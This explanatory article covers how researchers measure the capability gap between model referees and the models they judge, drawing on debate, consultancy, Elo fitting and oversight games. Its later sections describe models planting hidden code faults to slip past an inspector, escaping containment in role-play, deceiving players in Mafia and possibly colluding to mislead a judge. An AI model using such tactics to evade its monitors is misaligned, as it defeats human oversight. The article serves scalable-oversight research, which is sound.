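# Measuring the capability gap between a model referee and its players

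## What is the capability gap between a referee and its players?

Language models now routinely assess the work of other language models. They decide which of two answers is better, whether a program meets its specification or which side has won an argument, and developers use these decisions to compare or train systems. The model that decides is the referee, which many papers call the "judge". The models whose moves, arguments or answers it assesses are the players. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the referee and the players on a stated measure.

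Most of the interest is in gaps where the players are stronger than the referee, because research on scalable oversight needs referees that stay reliable in that case. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to do or check unaided. Such a referee is useful only if its verdicts still track the ground truth, which is the correct outcome regardless of the verdict.

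### A training loop with a learned referee

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained two copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate each other. The referee was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts about earlier debates.

Each game starts from a multiple-choice question about a short story. One copy defends the correct answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that human annotators marked as most tempting. In one published game, the question is why a family is travelling together. One player argues that they are missionaries off to colonize new planets, and the other that they hope to make money. Both players can read the story, but the referee sees only their speeches and the passages they quote. Each player writes an opening without seeing the other's,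 then a second speech replying to both openings. The referee reads all four speeches, names a winner and gives its confidence, between 50 and 100 per cent.

That confidence becomes the reward. The training procedure takes two alternative speeches for the same side of the same question, plays the debate on to its end from each, and records how confident the referee finally is in that side. Call the two results r(y₀) and r(y₁). The procedure turns them into a probability that the first speech is the better one:

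P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant that sets how strongly a difference in confidence affects the probability. Training then adjusts the player until its preference between the two speeches matches this probability. The adjusted model plays against itself again, and the process repeats.

The reward is calculated without the correct answer, so a speech that misleads the referee earns as much as one that informs it. The researchers knew the answer but used it only afterwards, to count how often the referee had been right.

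Self-play, in which a model learns by playing against a copy of itself, had its best-known successes in games that need no learned referee. In chess, a short program can detect checkmate as reliably in a game between two superhuman engines as in a game between beginners. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that a Go novice who could not judge a single move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, can still count the score at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, attribute AlphaZero's success to the fact that verifying who had won was computationally easy, even though no human could tell it where to play. A referee of this kind makes no errors, however strong the players are.

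No such program exists for most of what people want from language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and only human judgement (in the worst case, a court's) settles the meaning. A learned referee's verdict on a contract is a prediction, so it will sometimes be wrong, and how often may depend on the players.

Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would not need to be as capable as the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also published in 2018, listed a version of that assumption as an open question, namely whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The same question applies when the referee is a model.

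### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, is a zero-sum game for two players and a judge. Both players see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. At this point the judge might well think Bali the obvious choice, having forgotten about the passport. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies a fact that the judge had missed. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds for a given task and judge is an empirical question.

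In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. In the standard version, that answer is assigned and is correct half the time. Arnesen and colleagues treat consultancy as a simplified picture of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns from people's ratings of its output with nobody to argue back. It is a hard test for a referee. Before fine-tuning, their GPT-4-Turbo referee sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases.

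Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds, but the result depends on the form of consultancy. In double consultancy, the referee reads a case for each side, written by consultants who never see each other's arguments, so any remaining advantage for debate must come from refutation. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so it never has to argue for one it would not have given.

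Both protocols still need a standard to measure the referee against. The usual design is sandwiching, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces to Ajeya Cotra (2021) and to Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022). It uses a capable AI system that is more capable than a non-expert but less capable than an expert. The system can do the task but may not be aligned with what people want from it. The non-expert has to complete the task with the system's help, under some protocol such as debate, and end up with justified confidence in the result. The expert's answers serve as the reference for both the non-expert and the system. The protocol has worked if the non-expert's verdicts come close to the expert's.

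When a model replaces the non-expert, an answer key usually replaces the expert. The key might be the annotated answers to a reading test or hidden test cases for a program, and it can be weaker than an expert's judgment. Carro and colleagues wrote their own key for 100 pairs of true and false statements on subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and no specialist checked it. Sandwiching also requires someone who can already do the task well, and there will be no such person in the cases that motivate the research.

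### What "more capable" can mean

A player can be ahead of its referee in several respects, and a lead in one says little about the others.

A capability gap most naturally means that the player can solve problems the referee cannot, but this may hardly matter for refereeing. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to 1,000. Suppose a player claims there are 169, with 95 in the lower half of the range and 74 in the upper half, when the true count is 168. The opponent knows that the upper half contains only 73 and challenges that figure. The first player must then divide the 74 between two quarters of the range, and at least one of the new figures must also be false. Ten such steps shrink the range to a single number about which the player has made a false claim, and the referee only has to test whether that number is prime.

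At this size, anyone could count the primes directly. For numbers of 100 binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, but the dispute ends after about 100 halvings. The referee can therefore tell a true answer from a false one even though it could not have found the answer itself. To do this, it needs an opponent that can locate the false half and a last step it can carry out without error.

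Language models show a milder version of the same split. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that models which solved 60 to 74 per cent of a set of programming and logic problems were 76 to 91 per cent accurate when they only had to check an answer. This difference is known as the generator–verifier gap.

Persuasion is another separate skill. A debater assigned the false answer has to argue consistently against the answer it would have given itself, and has to assemble evidence for the false one. Carro and colleagues left out their debaters' accuracy on the questions because it covers only part of what the role requires. Their consultancy experiment shows that persuasion can raise confidence without improving accuracy. After a session with one consultant, the average confidence of 80 human judges rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while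 their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent (a change well within chance).

A model that is better at the work is not necessarily better at deceiving. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had some models plant a hidden fault in a working program and others inspect the code for it. Models with higher general ability won more often as saboteurs because more of their sabotaged programs functioned as the game required. Among the programs that did function, those by more capable models were no more likely to get past the inspector.

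The remaining sense of the gap is a difference in information. A player may have something the referee lacks, such as a document or the result of a search. The loop described above is an example. GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger by general measures than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which should have been easy for it to referee. The players were ahead only because they had read the story. Ranking the models by a general leaderboard would have given the gap the wrong sign.

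### How experimenters create a gap

The most direct method is to pair a stronger player with a weaker referee. Elasky and colleagues chose five such pairs and described each by the share of problems that either model solved alone. They used competition programming problems and logic problems from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

| Task | Player | Referee | Player solves | Referee solves | Difference (points) |
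|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |

All five pairs count as "a stronger player and a weaker referee", but the largest difference is nearly six times the smallest. Each pair also comes from a single developer, so the referee probably resembles its players in ways that a solve rate does not measure.

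Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards instead, such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by Elo rating, a number fitted to wins and losses. Every debater was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the referees were lower-ranked models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. They consider it an advantage that a leaderboard covers many abilities at once, perhaps including persuasiveness. The drawback is that a model can rank lower overall and still do well on the particular questions being debated. In their own check before any debate, model referees with no beliefs planted in their instructions chose the true statement about 80 per cent of the time. Human judges did so 48 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Many of the "weaker" models therefore had little room to improve on these questions, and Carro and colleagues concede that too narrow a gap may explain part of their mixed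 results.

Experimenters can also handicap the referee. They may give tools only to the players, or let only the players write out their reasoning before answering. Carro and colleagues cite Abhimanyu Sudhir and colleagues (2025) for the first method and Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) for the second. Experimenters may also hide a text from the referee, as in the short-story debates. Hiding a text is convenient because it works with any two models and the referee starts out close to guessing.

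A gap in information differs from a gap in ability. If a referee hasn't read a story, one accurate quotation can supply a missing passage, and access to the whole story closes the gap. But further disclosure won't help a referee that has a proof and cannot follow it, unless the players can break the argument into steps small enough for the referee to check. Earlier experiments support this distinction to some extent. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when the referee could not see the passage, but its advantage weakened when the referee could. This suggests that the debaters had partly been supplying evidence rather than improving the referee's reasoning. Carro and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, add that superhuman systems would probably differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. An error rate measured by hiding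 a text from the referee may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate when the players' advantage is better reasoning.

When a task has an answer key, one can find the referee's error rate by counting its mistakes. But people also want referees for tasks that have no key, where the error rate has to be predicted from a capability gap measured elsewhere. Engels and colleagues compare AI with other dangerous technologies, noting that the United States requires a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for aircraft and a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year for nuclear reactors. They propose to treat oversight similarly, as a probability of success that depends on the abilities of both the referee and the players.

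A useful measure of the capability gap should predict the referee's error rate before anyone relies on the referee. A difference in solve rates does not obviously do this. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair in the table have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet adding a critic made the Qwen referee clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and made no detectable difference to the gpt-oss referee.

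## How does an Elo rating turn wins into a gap?

The difference between two Elo ratings gives the probability that one competitor beats the other. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess in the 1960s. For a referee and a player, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_player − E_referee)/400))

Here p is the probability that the referee wins, meaning it reaches the right verdict or stops the player. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, and other values would rescale the ratings without changing any prediction.

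Equal ratings make the exponent zero, so the referee wins 50 per cent of the time. A referee 191 points ahead wins 75 per cent, and one 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1 per cent. Rearranging the formula turns a win rate back into a gap:

E_referee − E_player = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of winning. A win rate of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, which gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. Because the gap is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, adding points multiplies the odds, and every 400 points multiplies them by ten.

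When win rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent, small differences in win rate become large differences in rating. A referee that wins 99 per cent of its games is 798 points ahead, and one that wins 99.9 per cent is 1,200 points ahead, although it would take hundreds of games to tell the two win rates apart. To fail only once in 100,000 games, a referee would need a lead of 2,000 points.

### One rating for each role

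Unlike two chess players, a referee and a player do different jobs, so Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings, one as referee ("Guard") and one as player ("Houdini"). Each rating is a domain Elo, which describes one role in one game and comes only from that game's results. A general Elo measures broad ability and is usually taken from a public leaderboard.

Domain Elos are fitted to the results of games between every referee and every player. The results form a matrix with a row for each referee and a column for each player, where each entry is the share of games the referee won. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair in Wargames, a role-play in which one model tries to escape from a fictional AI company and another tries to contain it.

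An optimiser then searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates best match the matrix. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy, which for one entry is

−[p̂ log p + (1 − p̂) log(1 − p)]

where p̂ is the observed win rate and p is the predicted one. This quantity is smallest when the two are equal, and it grows quickly when a prediction is confident and wrong. If the referee actually won half its games, a prediction of 50 per cent costs 0.69 and a prediction of 99 per cent costs 2.31. The fit adds up the cost over all entries and adjusts every rating until the total stops falling.

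Fitting the whole matrix at once makes better use of the games than fitting each pair separately. If a referee wins 25 games out of 50, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent, or about 100 rating points either way. But each Wargames referee met 13 players, for a total of 650 games. If the players' ratings were known exactly, those games would determine the rating of an evenly matched referee to within about 27 points.

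Engels and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. They did this with 200 random seeds and took the intervals from the spread of the resulting ratings.

A domain Elo also depends on how the experimenters used the model. In the code-inspection game, the inspector judged each program five times independently, and the majority decided. The same model might get a different rating if it judged each program only once.

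The fit determines only differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every referee and every player would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Comparisons between games such as Wargames and debate should therefore use the gap between referee and player, where the arbitrary constant cancels, rather than the referees' ratings themselves.

A gap of zero means that the two sides are equally likely to win, but they may still differ in general ability because the rules can favour one side. In the code-inspection game, the strongest saboteurs did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, so their domain Elos were roughly equal despite the large difference in general ability.

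### Fitting a two-by-two matrix

Suppose two referees and two players produce these win rates for the referees:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A | 50% | 25% |
| Referee B | 75% | 50% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so referee A's rating can be set to 0. Referee A breaks even with player 1, so player 1's rating is also 0. Referee A wins 25 per cent against player 2, which puts player 2 at 191. Referee B wins 75 per cent against player 1, so its rating is also 191. Referee B and player 2 should therefore break even, which matches the remaining entry.

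If the last entry changes so that referee B beats player 2 in 90 per cent of games, no set of ratings fits all four entries exactly, because the other three still require the same ratings as before, which predict 50 per cent. With equal numbers of games in each pair, minimising the cross-entropy gives compromise ratings of 0 for referee A, 359 for referee B, 66 for player 1 and 112 for player 2.

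| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A against player 1 | 50% | 41% |
| Referee A against player 2 | 25% | 34% |
| Referee B against player 1 | 75% | 84% |
| Referee B against player 2 | 90% | 81% |

Every prediction is off by about 9 points, and the predicted order is wrong for referee B. Player 2 is the harder opponent for referee A but the easier one for referee B, perhaps because player 2 relies on a trick that referee B recognises. No choice of ratings can reproduce this pattern, because with a single number per role, whichever player is harder for one referee must be harder for all of them.

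More games would not help, because the bootstrap intervals would shrink but the ratings would still give the same wrong predictions. Comparing the fitted win rates with the observed ones for each pair reveals the problem.

### When guessing wins half the games

Under the Elo formula, a referee's win rate falls towards zero as the player gets stronger. This makes sense when the referee has to do something difficult to win, but not when it only has to choose between two answers, because a referee that guesses at random will be right half the time.

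How to interpret a win rate depends on how often random play would win. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the player is 400 general Elo points stronger than the referee, using a chain of intermediate referees where that helps. Debate had the highest rate, at 51.7 per cent, while the other three games ranged from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent. But they note that a debate referee choosing at random would score 50 per cent, only 1.7 points less, whereas a model acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

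One remedy, familiar from the scoring of multiple-choice tests, is to build the floor into the formula:

p = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 / (1 + 10^((E_player − E_referee)/400))

Under the corrected formula, a referee with the same rating as the player is right 75 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower is still right 54.5 per cent of the time. The correction can reverse the sign of a gap. A referee that is right 55 per cent of the time is 35 points ahead of the player under the ordinary formula but 382 points behind under the corrected one, which seems a better description of a referee that does little better than guessing.

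The corrected formula cannot represent a referee that does worse than chance, which may well happen when the referee listens to a skilled deceiver.

### A general rating from human votes

The best-known source of general Elos is the Chatbot Arena website. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

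The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), presents methods for choosing the pairs and for ranking the models from the votes. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model rather than a simple average of win rates, which would overrate any model that had met weak opponents. In this formula from 1952, each competitor has a strength s, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Writing s as 10^(E/400), where E is the competitor's rating, turns this into the Elo formula. Both models in an Arena contest do the same job, so each needs only one rating.

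A "both are bad" vote doesn't fit naturally into this scheme, because it is about the quality of both answers and the formula uses only differences.

The 14 models that Engels and colleagues used had Elo ratings from 1103 for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open model, to 1377 for OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. With that gap of 274 points, voters should prefer ChatGPT-4o's answer about 83 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-4o would not necessarily win 83 per cent of games as a referee with Llama as the player. Estimating the probability of oversight success from a general gap requires a fitted relation between the two kinds of rating. For a gap of 400 points, it may also require extrapolation, because that gap is wider than the whole range of models in the experiment.

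### Objections to Arena ratings

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and visitors often can't check whether an answer is right. Confident or neatly formatted answers may win votes that their content doesn't deserve. When some models, mostly weaker ones, didn't fit the predicted pattern in a simple counting game, Engels and colleagues suggested that Arena ratings might partly reflect how well a model suits human preferences.

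One can correct for style statistically by adding the difference in length or formatting to the formula as an extra term, so that the ratings account only for the votes these features don't explain. But a better answer is sometimes longer because it contains more of what the visitor needed, and the correction would then remove some ability along with the style. In a study of debate, it isn't obvious that one should remove style at all, because persuasiveness is part of what makes a player hard to referee.

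Other objections concern how the Arena treats different developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models and found that a few developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

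LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of this effect, putting it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and falling to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally strong variants would be rated about 14 points too high. LMArena also points out that a larger effect of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen variance. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

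So the bias from noise is probably small next to a gap of several hundred points. Selection among variants that really differ is harder to dismiss. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but "best" here means the variant voters like most, which may not be any more capable.

Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the version its developer sells, so a published rating may not apply to the model used in the experiment, although LMArena says that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the critics work at Cohere, which has entered its own models, as the paper discloses.

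The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all Arena data, which they could use to train models for the kinds of prompt that Arena visitors write. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9 per cent of the contests, and says the critics put the figure at 8.8 per cent. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a total of 38.6 per cent.

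To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Against a fixed opponent, that rise would equal about 200 Elo points. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. This is a fair objection to the exact number, especially since a model referee can have its own biases, but there could still be a smaller gain on the Arena itself.

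A rating with one number per model also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose that A beats B in 75 per cent of votes, B beats C in 75 per cent and C beats A in 75 per cent. The formula's best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Such a cycle can arise even when every voter has a consistent ranking. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each model beats the next by two votes to one. Condorcet described this paradox in elections in the eighteenth century. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) makes the related criticism that aggregate rankings assume that all users share the same preferences.

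Cycles are possible but not necessarily common. A large difference in ability probably outweighs most differences in taste, so the problem should matter most for models with similar ratings. Comparing observed and fitted win rates would reveal the problem here too.

The pool of models also changes. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 public models, while the official list of retired models contained only 47. If a retired model was never compared directly with a new one, the rating gap between them depends on a third model that was compared with both at different times. If visitors began asking harder questions in between, the two sets of votes would measure different things, which breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption that each model's strength is fixed. If no model had been compared with both groups, the gap between old and new would be as arbitrary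 as the gap between ratings from two different games. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, which leaves fewer votes for the weaker models that an experimenter might want as referees.

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025. They treated every model as fixed but acknowledge that developers may have updated some during that time.

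### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a general scale that doesn't use human votes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI gave the number as 41 in June 2026. The calculation resembles an Elo fit in which models play against tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic curve relates a model's ability to its expected score:

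score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

σ is again the logistic function. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks, so a model can get a rating without taking all of them. Epoch AI requires at least four results for a rating.

The ECI scale is arbitrary, as with Elo, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A difference in ECI doesn't give the probability that one model beats another, but it can be converted into time, because Epoch finds that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A referee 7 points behind its player is therefore about six months behind at that pace.

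Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Scores can therefore be compared across subjects, unlike domain Elo ratings from separate games.

Benchmark scores don't depend on what voters like, but developers can optimise for benchmarks too. Epoch warns that this may inflate some scores, particularly those of open-weight models. It tries to limit this by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model may also get a low general score even if it is very good at its speciality, which could make a specialised referee look weaker than it is.

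Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when it has no new results. In November 2026 the method was new. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises a problem that affects any logistic scale. The curve never reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability unless someone replaces it with a slightly lower number. On the Elo scale, choosing 99.9 instead of 99 per cent would add about 400 points.

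The highest score in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. In an earlier edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166. Because of the refitting, it would be unwise to subtract one of these scores from the other, and the two scores used to measure a capability gap should come from the same edition.

Even within one edition, the choice of index can decide which model is ahead. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra's general score is 166, 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1's. That lead is narrow, given that Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for some earlier leading models were 3 to 5 points wide. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. If Astra refereed code written by Fable 5.1, it would therefore be the stronger model on the general index but the weaker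 one on the software index.

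## Does a model's general rating predict how well it referees?

Anyone who picks a referee from a leaderboard assumes that a model with a higher general rating also judges better. Engels and colleagues tested this by plotting domain Elo against Chatbot Arena rating, with one curve for models as referees and another for the same models as players. Both referees and players mostly improved with general rating, but how much they improved varied widely between games. Predicting a referee's success therefore requires both curves for the game in question as well as the two models' general ratings.

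### The shape of the curve

Engels and colleagues expected the relation between general and domain Elo to have three parts. At first, a model has too little general ability to play the game at all (their example is a toddler at chess), so slightly more ability makes no difference. Past some threshold, more general ability raises domain Elo. Domain Elo stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

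They call this curve the "Double ReLU":

E(g) = E₁ + α [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

Here g is a model's general Elo and E(g) is its domain Elo. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. E₁ is the domain Elo on the lower plateau, g₁ is the general Elo where the rise begins, and g₂ is where it ends. The slope α is the number of domain points a model gains for each general point between g₁ and g₂.

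Below g₁, both ReLU terms are zero. Between g₁ and g₂, only the first term grows. Above g₂, both terms grow at the same rate and their growth cancels, so domain Elo stays at the upper plateau, E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁). Suppose the lower plateau is at 1000, the slope is 2, and the rise runs from a general rating of 1150 to 1300. A model with a general rating of 1120 then has a domain Elo of 1000, one rated 1200 has a domain Elo of 1100, and every model rated above 1300 has a domain Elo of 1300.

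The slope, α, determines how much a lead in general rating raises a referee's odds of beating a player. If α is 1, a referee that is 100 general points ahead of another is also 100 domain points ahead, so its odds of beating any given player are 1.8 times as high. If α is 0.25, the same lead multiplies the odds by only 1.15. If α is zero, the lead does not change the odds.

Engels and colleagues made the middle section straight for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the real relation may bend.

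### A test on a counting game

They first tried the curve on a game with no oversight in it. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player has a perfect strategy, which is to say 1 and then stop at 6, 11, 16 and 21 on later turns. A player who stops at 16 will win because the opponent can get only as far as 17, 18, 19 or 20, and 21 is then within reach. By the same reasoning, a player who stops at 1 can get to 6, then 11, then 16, whatever the opponent does.

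Each model read the rules and wrote a program, and the programs played each other. Domain Elo was flat among the models with the lowest Arena ratings, rose with Arena rating in the middle of the range, and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. Some models didn't fit this pattern, particularly at the lower end.

This supports the general shape, but an upper plateau was bound to appear in a game that a short program can play perfectly. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for judging an argument or inspecting a program, so there is less reason to expect a plateau at any particular rating in those tasks. The counting game also has no referee, since its two roles differ only in who starts.

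### Choosing between four fits

A given set of models may not cover all three parts of the curve. Engels and colleagues give the example of chess ratings for students at MIT, which would probably show neither plateau. They therefore considered four versions: a straight line (two free parameters), a line with only the lower plateau (three), a line with only the upper plateau (three), and the full curve (four).

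The full curve can always fit at least as well as the others because it includes them as special cases. To allow for this, Engels and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra parameter:

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed ratings under that version's best fit. The best version by this criterion is the one with the lowest AIC. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, that is, if it makes the ratings more than 2.7 times as probable.

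With 14 models, this criterion penalizes complicated curves rather lightly. A common correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points. To beat the straight line, the full curve has to raise ln L by more than 2 without the correction and by more than about 3.7 with it.

The criterion also compares the candidates only over the range of the data. If all 14 models are on the rising part of the curve, a straight line will probably score best even if the curve levels off just above the strongest model's rating.

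### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then fitted curves for four games in which one model tries to catch or stop another. They describe the results using the slopes of the two lines.

| Game | Player's aim | Referee's aim | Player's line | Referee's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid discovery | Find the liar | Rises | Rises more steeply |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Win the argument | Choose the true answer | Flat | Rises |
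| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden fault | Flag the program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Escape | Prevent the escape | Mostly flat | Rises |

Mafia is a party game about finding a liar. The player is the only member of the Mafia, and the referee model plays all five villagers, who don't know which of the six is lying. Each night, the Mafia eliminates one villager. Each day, everyone still in the game speaks three times and then votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins if it survives until only one villager is left.

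Skill at detecting deception and skill at practising it both rise roughly in proportion to general Elo, but detection rises faster. Part of this difference may arise because a better referee model improves five villagers at once, while there is only one Mafia member. Engels and colleagues caution that these rates could change with more than one Mafia member or with players of mixed ability.

In Debate, the player takes the role of both debaters, who defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds and see everything said so far. The referee then reads the transcript and picks a side. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and PrOntoQA (logical deduction). The lines in the table are for TruthfulQA. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results,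 but on BoolQ both lines were mostly flat, so a higher general rating made little difference to how well a model refereed.

Engels and colleagues expected the player's line to be flat, because debate is adversarial. A stronger model makes a better case for the false answer, but its opponent also makes a better case for the true one. These effects cancel out only if the debaters really oppose each other. If two capable debaters worked together to mislead the referee, all their extra ability would make the referee's job harder. Engels and colleagues mention this possibility but do not study it.

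It is harder to explain why the referee's line rises. TruthfulQA has no passage to hide from the referee, so a more capable referee may know more of the answers and might do nearly as well without reading the speeches. Because there are only 20 questions, each answer a referee already knows can add five percentage points to its score, and this helps against every player because the questions are the same. Adding opponents would reduce the noise from individual games but wouldn't broaden the sample of questions.

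Backdoor Code shows the opposite pattern. The player alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result on one particular input. The referee then inspects the program, with all comments removed, and says whether someone has tampered with it. The programs come from 225 competition-level exercises. The player gets up to five attempts to produce a fault that meets the requirements, and loses without an inspection if they all fail.

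The players' line is much steeper than the referees', which Engels and colleagues call concerning. The referees' line starts higher, so the players had no clear advantage in the range tested, but they would eventually overtake the referees if both lines continued.

This is less certain than it looks, because the stronger players owed their advantage to producing more working faults, not better hidden ones. The player's win rate is the product of two probabilities:

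P(player wins) = P(fault works) × P(fault escapes notice, given that it works)

Suppose the second probability stays at 40 per cent. As the share of working faults rises from 25 to 50 and then to 100 per cent, the player's win rate rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40 per cent. On the Elo scale, the first step adds 141 points and the second 170, so the line looks steep and fairly straight. But the rise must stop there, because the share of working faults can't exceed 100 per cent. The player would improve further only if it learned to hide faults better, and the experiment showed no sign of this.

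The faults in this game were also simple. They had to get past automated tests and the referee, but Engels and colleagues say they were often obvious to humans. Real attacks may be spread across several files, which could make general ability matter more than it does in this game.

In Wargames, each game covers five simulated months. Every month, the player and the referee each submit a plan of five actions to a narrator, always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens and tells each side only what that side would know. After the fifth month, the narrator decides whether the player has escaped. The model in the referee's role therefore acts as a guard and doesn't decide who won.

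The player line may be mostly flat because the models all played in much the same way. When the narrator scored the transcripts for eight broad strategies, different models had similar profiles. Engels and colleagues also tried to make stronger players win more often by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed.

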